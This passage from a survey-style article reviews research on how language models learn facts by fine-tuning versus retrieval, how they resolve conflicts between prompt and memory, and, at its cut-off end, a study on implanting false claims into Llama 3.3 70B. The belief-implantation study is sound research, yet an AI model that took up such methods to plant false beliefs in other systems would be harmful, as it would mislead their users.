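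Varied training examples also affect how precisely a model can use a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares Qwen3 models trained on one repeated sentence in two formats with models trained on restatements, questions and implications of the same facts. The models trained on repeated sentences scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than strict marking, so many of their answers were only roughly right. The gap was 3 to 4 points for the models trained on varied examples. But some of those examples state what follows from a fact, so they supply inferences as well as new wordings.

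### Facts learned by rote

A model can also learn a new wording after it has learned the facts. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as a person's mother or a book's author. They first trained models on the facts in a form with almost no meaning, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a new token that stands for the relation. After 20 passes, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered only 36% of questions in ordinary wording.

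They then trained it for one more pass on half of the facts, using one ordinary wording for each relation. Its accuracy on the other half, in ten wordings it had not trained on, rose to 76%. More rote learning beforehand made this second phase work better. For the facts about authors, accuracy on new wordings was 35% after three rote passes and 98% after ten. The effect also appeared in seven other models, the largest with about 14 billion weights.

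These scores probably overstate how well the models understood the questions. An answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the generated text, and most subjects had only one trained fact. After both phases, Qwen gave the right name 97% of the time when the prompt contained only the subject, and 26% of the time when small talk followed the subject. It assigned the right answer a probability of only about 17% immediately after a newly worded question, up from near zero before the second phase.

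Even so, Wu and colleagues improved recall of facts they left out of the second phase, and Jang and colleagues improved recall of facts the model had not yet seen. In both experiments, the models learned wordings from other facts.

Narrow recall is therefore not a reliable sign that a model learned a fact by fine-tuning. The two copies of Pythia learned the same facts from the same sentences, yet one failed every list request and the other failed almost none. As with reversal, a researcher could interpret such a failure only by knowing which forms of request appeared in the model's earlier training text.

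### Recognising a fact without recalling it

A model may recognise an answer that it can't produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compared open questions, such as what cures an invented disease, with questions that name a candidate cure and ask whether it is correct. They fine-tuned eight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten paraphrases of each of 150 invented facts. The training data contained no questions of either kind.

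The models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them, though most could do both with enough training. When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score.

Recognizing a fact is easier than recalling it, partly because the question puts the answer in the prompt and partly because a guess is right half the time. Guessing alone doesn't explain the gap. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, for an average recognition score of 84%. If it knew a share k of the results and guessed the rest, k + (1 − k)/2 would equal 84%, so k would be 68%, still well above the 50% it recalled.

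Among facts stored in a model's weights, the gap between recognition and recall is larger for those that appeared rarely in training. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For older events, which probably appear less often in training text, the models often could only recognise the answer, or could neither recognise nor recall it. For more recent events they could do both. The shift came with earlier events for share prices, the most widely reported of the three, and was never complete for lottery numbers.

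The two kinds of question can also give conflicting evidence about which fact a model holds. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer to open questions but accepted both the new and old answers as correct. None of the new training texts said that the old answer was wrong.

### Rewording the request when the fact is in the prompt

Narrow recall would distinguish facts learned by fine-tuning from facts given in a prompt only if it disappeared when the fact was in the prompt. There seems to be no data-matched test of this. Jang and colleagues did not put the statement about a capital in the prompt and then ask for it in list form, so it is unknown whether the copy of the model that scored zero would have succeeded.

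Wu and colleagues made the closest comparison, putting a fact in the prompt in one wording and asking about it in ten others. Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with the fact in its prompt than after the two phases of training. But the training included practice at answering questions about other facts, which the prompted model didn't get. Wu and colleagues also describe the prompted model's probabilities inconsistently. In the main text, they report that it gives the right answer a high probability even after unrelated questions, but in an appendix they report low probabilities throughout.

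Some studies of retrieval-augmented generation vary the wording of the question but do not compare the results with fine-tuning. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) tested Atlas, an older model that searches for documents before it answers. Giving Atlas the same relevant passage for every wording of a question made its answers more consistent, but not completely consistent.

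In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), accuracy was 37.0% on the original questions and 36.4% on reworded versions written by a model that could see the right answers, which helped it preserve the questions' meaning. Without the answers, the model often changed what a question meant, and accuracy fell to 27.4%. Some apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore come from faulty paraphrases. Individual answers can also change while average accuracy stays about the same, and both studies used real facts, which the models may have partly recalled from their weights.

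## How do fine-tuning and retrieval compare as ways to supply new facts?

Developers often need to give a trained model facts it has never seen, such as recent news or a company's internal documents. They can fine-tune the model on the documents or use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to put relevant passages in the prompt. Some systems instead turn the passage into a small weight update at answer time. Retrieval has usually done better than fine-tuning, but these comparisons test whole systems. The retrieval score depends partly on how good the search is, and the fine-tuning score depends on what the training text looks like. The results therefore don't establish that models hold facts from the prompt in a fundamentally different way from facts in the weights.

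### An early comparison

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues tested three models, each with 7 billion weights, on news too recent for their training data. They split Wikipedia text about events in the United States from August to November 2023 into short passages, and GPT-4 wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about them. For fine-tuning, they trained each model on the passages alone. For retrieval, they represented passages and questions as vectors and added the passages closest to each question, up to five, to the prompt.

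| Model | No new facts | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with paraphrases | Fine-tuning and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 32.6% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.0% |

Guessing would score 25%. The models did better even without the news, partly because they could work out some answers from facts learned in earlier training.

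Fine-tuning on the plain passages barely helped two of the models and made Llama 2 worse. In the last column, the fine-tuned Llama scored 26 percentage points lower than the original model even with the retrieved passages in its prompt. Training had evidently damaged its ability to answer questions from text it was given, so its score of 21.9% may understate how much of the news it learned.

Training on ten paraphrases of each passage worked better, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases for all three models. The training loss also dropped sharply after each pass through the data, which suggests that the models were memorising the text. Ovadia and colleagues proposed that a model learns a new fact only if the training data repeats it in many different wordings. However, adding paraphrases also adds repetitions, so their experiment can't show how much the varied wording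 helped.

The test also suited retrieval unusually well, because GPT-4 wrote each question from one of the passages the system searched, as Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge. They also used exam questions in five subjects, such as anatomy and prehistory, with Wikipedia articles on each subject as the source. Retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of 30 comparisons on these questions, but never by more than about 11 points, compared with about 37 on the news questions.

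### Training on questions

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, found a case where fine-tuning did better than retrieval. They used over 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, each meant to require more than one fact. They trained models on the raw text and also on questions with answers.

Mistral 7B scored 27.6% with no new facts, 32.0% after training on the raw text, 65.4% with retrieval and 81.3% after training on questions. The order was the same for two Llama models.

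It is unclear how much of the 81.3% reflects knowledge of the events. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions from the same passages, so some training questions may have given away test answers. The models may also have learned to spot the right option without knowing the facts. After the same kind of training on general science questions, which don't depend on recent events, they scored 78% to 87%, almost as high as their 81% to 88% on the news.

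Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) give further reason to doubt that Yang and colleagues' models learned many new facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, they trained different parts of a model on facts it did not know. The model learned 1% of the facts when they updated only the attention weights, and 94% when they updated only the feed-forward weights, which process each token separately. Yang and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and they added these only to the attention queries and values. Although the two studies used different models and settings, this could explain why the raw text taught Yang and colleagues' models so little. If so, training on questions mostly taught the models how to do the test.

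### How much depends on the search?

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *RING*, which shows how much the result depends on the search system. They collected about 170,000 Chinese news articles from June and July 2025, after the Qwen3 models' training data ended, and translated them into English. GPT-5 wrote 10,000 questions, which the models answered without multiple-choice options. The fine-tuned models trained first on the articles and then on questions and answers about them. The table shows some of the English results.

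| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No new facts | 6.75% | 7.26% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 21.37% | 22.70% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 26.92% | 28.78% |
| Retrieval, top result from BGE-M3 | 28.57% | 26.54% |
| Retrieval, top result from OpenAI's search model | 29.99% | 27.96% |
| Retrieval, top result from Qwen's 8B search model | 33.83% | 31.80% |
| Retrieval, ten results from Qwen's search model, best three kept | 39.51% | 38.26% |
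| RING | 35.08% | 41.19% |

For the 8B model, every retrieval system beat ordinary fine-tuning, but their scores ranged from 28.57% to 39.51%. The model and the articles were the same throughout, so the differences came from how each system searched and how many passages it put in the prompt. For the 14B model, full fine-tuning beat retrieval with BGE-M3 or OpenAI's search model but lost to retrieval with Qwen's. Testing only BGE-M3 would have suggested that retrieval suits the smaller model and fine-tuning the larger one.

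None of the systems was certain to have the right article in the prompt, so when the best one failed on about 60% of the questions, the search may have missed the article or the model may have misread it. A researcher can separate these causes by giving the model the correct source. *ListQA* (2026), a test that asks for lists of facts, does this. With the source Wikipedia page in the prompt, every model improved greatly but still made mistakes, especially the smaller ones, which had trouble combining facts. The ranking of the models also changed. Gemma 4 31B scored below GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite when answering from memory, but above both with the page.

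The last row of the table shows Xu and colleagues' own method, which stores the news articles in the model's weights, in an added copy of part of each layer. The method also teaches the model to write out a relevant passage from memory before it answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for reproducing the right passage and answering correctly. This stage raised the 8B model's accuracy from 28.41% to 35.08%, even though its questions were about different articles from those in the test. The model must therefore have already stored some facts that it could not yet recall reliably, as the models in Jang and colleagues' experiment had.

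With the 14B model, RING beat every retrieval system in English, but the best retrieval system was slightly ahead in Chinese. The 8B version of RING began its English answers after 0.40 seconds, compared with 4.05 seconds for the best retrieval system. But RING needs further training for each new batch of news.

### Thousands of versions of each passage

Developers can also improve fine-tuning by writing better training text. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this can help, using 974 questions about 200 Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a reading test in which every answer is a phrase from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B answered 31.31% of the questions correctly without the passages and 91.38% with the passages in its prompt.

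Tang and colleagues then had the same model rewrite the passages many times, following seven different instructions, such as to explain a passage like a teacher, work out its implications or write a discussion between two readers. They trained Qwen on these texts and tested it without the passages.

Accuracy rose to 87.68% with 22 million tokens of rewritten text, and to 91.27% with 120 million tokens, or about 3,200 texts for each passage. The higher score is only about one question short of the score with the passages in the prompt. *SPA* also reports that, on a different set of questions, an earlier method called Active Reading raised the scores of models with about 8 billion weights above those of models that had the full source in their prompts.

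The study also helps separate the effect of variety from that of repetition, which Ovadia and colleagues could not do. An older method called SEAL uses reinforcement learning to train the model that generates the text. With the same 120 million tokens, training on SEAL's texts brought accuracy to 74.23%, while training on simple paraphrases brought it to 86.86%. SEAL's texts were much more alike than the others in their words and grammar. Since all these models trained on the same amount of text, repetition alone can't explain the differences. Variety probably explains them, although the texts may also have differed in how accurate and complete they were.

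This result required training text about 4,000 times as long as the original passages, while the prompted model only had to read a passage once. The generated texts also included questions and answers, some of which may have resembled the test questions, even though the generator had no access to the test. More text does not always lead to high accuracy. On multiple-choice questions about documents of around 5,000 tokens, training on 455 million tokens raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy only from 39.27% to 57.03%.

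### Damage to older facts

Unlike adding a passage to the prompt, fine-tuning can make a model forget facts it learned earlier. Researchers often call the resulting wrong answers hallucinations. Huang and colleagues used the word more narrowly, for inferences from arbitrary associations.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this question in PaLM 2, a Google model. They asked the model each question many times and treated a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

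The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point where accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and including them had made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its answers to other questions had become worse. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a formula to the results:

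accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same for unknown facts. Suppose half of the training facts are known and half are unknown. If the model learns only the known half, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6%. If it learns everything, accuracy falls to 36.4%.

Later work suggests this damage is avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced it in newer models, where accuracy on older facts dropped by about 15 percentage points as the models learned new ones. They then added a loss term that penalized the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the drop to about two points, and the model still learned almost as many new facts.

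They also found that the damage depends on what the new facts are about. If a model learns that an invented city with a realistic name, such as "Bergadena", is in Greece, it may start making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented cities had code names such as "Loc_fcfb42", the model forgot almost nothing, even after training on a million new facts. Models therefore seem to forget because new facts interfere with older ones about similar things, rather than because they run out of room.

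The mixture of facts in the training data also affects how accurately a model recalls older facts. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on four kinds of facts about invented people, such as their birth years and universities. When all the training facts of one kind were new, accuracy on older facts of that kind fell by more than half. The drop was much smaller when the training data kept some known facts of the same kind, or when a few known facts were added near the end of training. The late addition also restored the model's attention to the person's name in the question.

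### Three causes of an advantage for retrieval

Retrieval can do better than fine-tuning for at least three reasons:

1. The model can read the fact when it answers, so it does not have to recall it.
2. The search found the right passage. If it often fails, retrieval loses some or all of its advantage.
3. The training text was too thin, with too few versions of each fact for the model to learn it well.

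Only the first is about the difference between reading a fact and recalling it. Tang and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate how much the other two matter, because the model, the passages and the questions stay the same. Their prompted model always had the right passage. Suppose instead that a search system finds it for a share r of the questions, and that the model falls back to its original 31.31% on the rest. Its accuracy with retrieval would then be

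91.38% × r + 31.31% × (1 − r).

If the search succeeds 80% of the time, this comes to 79.4%. The table shows how often the search would have to succeed for retrieval to match each fine-tuned model.

| Training text | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Search success needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 generated texts per passage | 58.2% | 45% |
| 27 generated texts per passage | 70.7% | 66% |
| 22 million tokens | 87.7% | 94% |
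| 120 million tokens | 91.3% | 99.8% |

At 80% search success, retrieval would beat the first two models and lose to the last two, although all four keep the facts in their weights. A win for retrieval therefore doesn't prove that facts in the prompt and facts in the weights are different kinds of knowledge. The calculation is simplified, since a wrong passage could mislead the model or contain a useful hint, but changing the fallback score would not make a win for retrieval proof of such a difference.

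The first cause remains, however. Qwen needed only one copy of a passage in its prompt, but thousands of texts to do equally well from its weights. This large difference in how efficiently the model takes in a fact doesn't show whether the fact behaves differently once learned, because the answers to the SQuAD questions are all phrases stated in the passages. A better test would ask both the model trained on 120 million tokens and the original model with the passages in its prompt to reverse the facts or combine them. Since the two do equally well on direct questions, poor search or thin training text would be unlikely to explain any remaining difference.

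## Which does a model follow when its prompt and its memory disagree?

A passage in the prompt helps only if the model uses it, and the model may already have learned a different answer. Researchers call this disagreement between the prompt and the model's weights a knowledge conflict. The passage may be right, because the world has changed since training, or it may contain an error.

If a model keeps its answer when the prompt contradicts it, the answer presumably came from the weights. Resistance to contradiction could therefore be a sign that a fact was memorised in training rather than retrieved from the prompt, but it could also just reflect how strong the evidence is on each side.

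### The standard test

Most experiments have the same three steps:

1. Ask the model a question with no other text and record its answer.
2. Put a passage that gives a different answer in the prompt.
3. Ask again, and count how often the model gives the passage's answer, its earlier answer or neither.

The first step is needed because a model that never learned a fact has no memory that could conflict with the passage. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models and found that some of the smaller ones almost never answered from memory when the prompt named the wrong author for a book. Many of these models could not name any of the authors without the passage, so we can't tell from their answers how they handle a conflict.

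Two well-known early studies had opposite results, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct answer in passages with another name, and their seven models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that supported a wrong answer, and models adopted that answer about 96% of the time when they saw no other source.

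Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the quality of the passages. Replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" in an article about the French capital leaves in details such as the Seine and the Eiffel Tower, so most of the text still describes Paris. A passage written about Lyon from the start would have no such clues. Real documents can have a similar effect. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) cites earlier work in which models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the document.

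The two studies also used different models, three years apart, and Jeripity Venkata did not test the explanation directly. Fouilhé and colleagues provide some support for it. They replaced a one-sentence contradiction with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the same false claim. This raised the probability of the false answer in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. Length alone can't explain the increase, since adding unrelated text of about the same length often lowered the probability.

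### When the model has already answered

Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. The questions covered obscure, moderately known and well-known subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Each contradiction in the prompt was a single sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the real director was Gus Trikonis).

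In one condition, the prompt contained only this sentence and the question. In another, the model had answered the question earlier in the conversation. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt included an instruction to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, well known | After answering, obscure | After answering, well known | Told to use own knowledge |
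|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

Four of the five models followed the sentence 94% to 100% of the time when given it alone, however well known the subject was. Llama was the exception, partly because some of the false answers were absurd. For instance, one sentence gave an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of Rand Paul, a living American politician.

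Models followed the sentence in the prompt less often when they had first answered the question themselves, especially for well-known subjects. In a formula Jeripity Venkata fitted for Claude, each tenfold increase in a subject's monthly page views multiplies the odds that Claude follows the sentence by about 0.41 (a coefficient of −0.391 on the natural log of page views). If Claude follows the sentence 95% of the time for a subject with 100 monthly views, the formula predicts 76% for a subject with 10,000.

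In this condition, the model's first answer is also in the prompt, so the conflict is no longer simply between the prompt and the weights. Quoting that answer in the user's message had much less effect, and GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. So it seems to matter that the answer appears as the model's own earlier turn. But only the longer conversation introduced the false sentence with "New source disagrees", and that wording could have made the models more cautious. The effect of popularity is harder to explain by wording, which was the same for obscure and well-known subjects.

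Without the contradicting sentence, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so some of the answers they gave up were probably guesses. In the version that quoted its first answer back, Llama switched to the false answer 83.0% of the time if its first answer had been wrong and 56.6% of the time if it had been right. DeepSeek's low scores need caution for a different reason, because about a quarter of its responses after it had answered the question gave neither answer.

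The instruction made the biggest difference. When the prompt told the models to answer only from the document, all five followed the document 100% of the time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed the same document at most 12% of the time. The document and the facts in the weights were the same in both cases, so a model's usual response to a conflict is weak evidence of what it remembers. For example, Gemini hardly ever kept its own answer by default, but did so almost every time it was told to.

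### Plausible and absurd passages

The 100% figure does not hold for every kind of passage. Sun and colleagues first asked a model each question in several wordings and kept only the answers it gave consistently. They then compared passages that agreed with those answers, passages that plausibly contradicted them and passages that absurdly contradicted them. For example, a model might answer that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible alternative is that the gravity of Mars made them, and an absurd one is that they came from a dance party.

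When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with passages that matched its memory. Models easily copied the relevant sentence from an absurd passage, so they could evidently find the information. But answering a question takes more than copying, and some of the drop could come from difficulty interpreting a strange text.

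GPT-5.2 also had trouble ignoring a passage. When told to use only its own knowledge, it gave its original answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if the passage was absurd, and 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted it.

That looks inconsistent with Jeripity Venkata's results, in which GPT-5.5 almost always ignored the document when told to. The difference probably has at least two causes besides the change of model. First, Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned that the document might contain errors. Second, that document was a single sentence without supporting evidence, whereas Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from real sources, on questions with more than one acceptable answer. A model that changes its answer after reading such a passage has disobeyed the instruction, but the change may be reasonable given the evidence.

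Repetition can also count as evidence. Sun and colleagues added explanations to some of the plausible passages and compared these versions with passages of about the same length that only repeated the original text. Repetition raised scores about as much as explanations did, or more, on tasks that required the passage, and it lowered scores less on tasks that required the model's own knowledge.

Conflicts can even affect a model that grades other models' answers. In one case, GPT-4o had only to check whether a response matched the reference answer. The question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "yes". The response agreed, but it also repeated dangerous advice from its source, such as putting motor oil on the tooth, so GPT-4o applied information about dentistry from its training and marked the response incorrect.

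### Facts that change

Augenstein describes an experiment in which passages that contradicted unchanging facts influenced models more than passages that contradicted facts that change over time or that people dispute. The experiment used DynamicQA, a set of questions about all three kinds of fact built by Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024). The result is the opposite of what we would expect if resistance reflected how certain a model is. The training data probably contains several answers for a fact that changes, such as who holds an office, so models should resist contradiction less on those facts.

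The study's measure may explain part of this result. It estimates how far a passage shifts the model's distribution of answers, not which answer the model finally gives. Suppose a passage raises the probability of answer B to 90% for two facts, one unchanging and one changing. If B started at zero for the unchanging fact and 30% for the changing one, the shifts are 90 and 60 points, although the model ends up equally likely to answer B. However, if this were the main reason, the shift should also depend on how varied the model's answers were before it saw the passage. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary of the study, that correlation was only 0.003, compared with −0.27 for how changeable the fact was and −0.10 for popularity.

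Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect by counting how often editors had revised each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The number of revisions did not predict resistance, while popularity did. But most of the questions were about facts that never change, such as a film's director, and the count included edits to every part of an entry. The study therefore doesn't contradict DynamicQA, which includes facts that change.

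### Size, frequency and wording

Fouilhé and colleagues used prompts that make a false statement and then ask about it, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They made 47,299 of these prompts by pairing 218 countries with other countries' capitals, and they also tested five other kinds of fact, such as the sport an athlete plays.

Larger models generally kept the memorised answer more often, although results varied greatly between model families. Further training after pretraining had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of memorised answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 models, but raised it by 20.9 points in the version of Ministral trained to follow instructions.

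*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) reported that how often a fact appears in the pretraining text correlates strongly with which answer a model gives. Fouilhé and colleagues re-examined this claim and found a clear relationship in 17 of their 31 models, but none in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3 models reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as the Pythia models, so even rarely mentioned countries may have appeared often enough for the models to learn them thoroughly. The relationship might also be missing because frequency was measured in a general collection of texts, not in Qwen's own training data.

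The wording of the question could matter more than any of these factors. Replacing the question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 80 as the largest effect of wording). Unrelated text between the false statement and the question also had large effects. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but the same kind of text lowered it by up to 39 points in some other models.

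Other changes to the input can have similar effects. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) reports that models rely more on memory as the prompt gets longer. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) tested models that can process images. These models usually followed the prompt when it named the subject in text, but followed their memory when it showed the subject in a picture. The researchers attribute this to the extra layers a model needs to recognise a picture, which leave too few layers for the prompt to suppress recall from memory.

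None of these changes to the prompt alters the weights. If plant biology or the words "of course" in the prompt can reverse the outcome, one conflict test can't establish how firmly a model holds a fact, let alone whether it stores facts in its weights in a distinctive way. Artificial tests may also exaggerate the conflict between prompt and memory. Augenstein reports that models resist the prompt more in these tests than in tests with real documents, and that conflicts are rare in the documents search systems find.

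### Controlling what the model remembers

Page views and word counts are only rough estimates of what a model learned. Training a model on invented facts avoids this problem and lets the researcher choose what the model learns from the surrounding text.

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. To create a conflict, they put a biography with altered details in the prompt and asked about one of those details. The four kinds of training data in the table led to very different behaviour.

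| Training documents | Could the model use a passage about a new person? | Which source did it follow in a conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph about a person | No | Memory |
| Two paragraphs about each of three people | Yes | The prompt |
| The same, with 1% of details wrong in the first paragraph about a person | At first, but accuracy ended at 31.5% | The prompt early in training, then increasingly memory |
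| The same errors, with some people much more common than others | Yes, with 84.0% accuracy | Increasingly memory for the most common 5% of people, the prompt for the rarest 5% |

When a document describes someone twice, the model can predict the second description either by copying from the first or by recalling what it has learned about the person. If the first description is always right, copying always works, even for people the model hasn't learned about yet. If 1% of the details in first descriptions are wrong, copying is right at most 99% of the time, so recall becomes the better choice once it is more accurate than that. Recall may never become that accurate for a rare person, in which case copying remains better.

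The models in the second row had learned the facts and were confident of them, but they still followed the prompt. This held even when some people appeared more often than others in the training documents, as long as the documents contained no errors. Storing a fact in the weights, even strongly, is therefore not enough to make a model resist a prompt that contradicts it. The training text must also show that earlier statements in a document can be wrong.

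The evidence from an existing language model is much more limited. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight questions about where people live. One answer it learned was that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the model a prompt saying "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg", an invented city, and asked where she lives. Before fine-tuning, the model always answered Kjheergg. Afterwards it sometimes answered Kingston, and the probability of Kingston rose even when the model still followed the prompt.

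This is direct evidence that fine-tuning on a fact can make a model keep giving that fact when the prompt contradicts it. But the training examples contained only questions and answers, so they may also have taught the model to answer such questions without using a passage. In that case, the result would come partly from a change in how the model uses the prompt, and not just from a stronger memory of Kingston.

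Chan and colleagues also developed a theory of how a model chooses. In their simplified model, the prediction is

αg + (1 − α)h,

where g is the prediction from the weights, h is the prediction from the prompt, and α depends on the input. Training pushes α towards whichever prediction has the lower expected loss. For a question with C possible answers and N training examples, the extra loss from imperfect recall is roughly (C − 1)/2 × log(N)/N, ignoring smaller terms. With ten possible answers, this is about 1.04 after ten examples and 0.03 after 1,000. More examples do not reduce the errors that come from irrelevant material in the prompt, so the model eventually relies on its weights if the answer is predictable enough.

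Small transformers trained on a sorting task stopped using the prompt sooner for common categories than for rare ones, as the theory predicts. When the inputs were noisy enough to make recall unreliable, the models kept using the prompt. The choice therefore depends on how well the prompt and memory each predict the answer. However, *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a transformer on questions that assume something false taught it to use those assumptions, but not to ignore them when they were irrelevant.

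### More exposure without more resistance

Seeing a fact more often doesn't always make a model more resistant to contradiction, though these results might suggest it does. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, found an exception when they trained small models on records of simple puzzle games in which a player removes obstacles with the right tools. For example, a key usually opens a chest, but in some games the lock has changed and only a different tool, such as a hammer, works. The key also fails one time in five by chance, so a single failure doesn't show whether the lock has changed.

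If the lock has changed in a share ν of games, the probability that it has changed after k failures of the key is

ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k).

When ν is 5%, one failure raises this probability from 5% to 21%, and a second raises it to 57%. The player in the training games switched tools with these probabilities, and the models learned to do almost the same. Of the probability they divided between the two tools, they gave the hammer 22% after one failure and 56% after two. When the lock changed in 30% of games, they gave the hammer 67% after one failure.

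The researchers also varied how often each rule appeared, from 900 to 90,000 of the 9 million training games. Models did not stick more firmly to rules they had seen more often. Their choices changed less with each failure for the rarest rules, and followed the formula closely for rules they had seen often. With more exposure to a rule, models learned both what usually works and how much a failure should count against it.

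In these puzzles, models switched from memory to the prompt sooner for rules that often changed, the opposite of what the DynamicQA study found for real facts. This may be because the training games showed exactly when to switch, while ordinary text may name several holders of an office without showing anyone correctly update an old answer.

Later training can also change how a model responds to the same evidence. For the hammer with the 5% rule, reinforcement learning that rewarded only winning lowered the share of switches from 22% to 10% after one failure but raised it from 56% to 77% after two. Switching was worthwhile after two failures but not after one. The training therefore did not make the models more resistant to switching in general.

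Most of the models had only 10.7 million weights, and the contradiction came from a failed tool rather than a statement in a document. In a preliminary test of OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pretrained language model, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the more strongly the model initially preferred a tool, the less it switched after one failure. This does not show that exposure increases resistance to switching in large models, because a strong initial preference could come from a rule that appears often or from one that rarely fails.

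Models learned different things about contradictions from the biographies than from the puzzles. In Kim and colleagues' documents, a detail that disagreed with a well-learned fact was always an error, so greater exposure gave the model more reason to rely on memory. In the puzzles, repeated failures usually meant that the rule had changed, so greater exposure helped the model learn when to abandon it. Both kinds of model stored what they had learned in their weights, but whether they resisted contradictory information depended on how reliable memory and the prompt had each been during training.

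## Can a fact in the prompt be held as firmly as a trained one?

A model can act on a claim in its prompt without treating it as its own knowledge. Suppose the prompt includes the claim that the capital of Drevonia is Kalmet, and the user asks where to find the foreign embassies. The model could answer "According to the information provided, the capital is Kalmet, so probably there", or just "In Kalmet, the capital". Both answers use the claim, but only the second presents it as the model's own knowledge. If the user then asks "Are you sure?", the model may defend the claim or drop it.

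Naming a source may therefore be another behavioural signature, since a model might name one for a fact it read in the prompt but not for a fact it learned in training. Resistance to contradiction also needs further study, because the usual knowledge-conflict test doesn't show how well a fact from the prompt survives a challenge. Researchers often say that a model "believes" a claim if it uses the claim as its own knowledge and sticks to it. The word describes behaviour here and implies nothing about what the model experiences.

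### Three ways to implant a claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, one at a time. They compared three methods:

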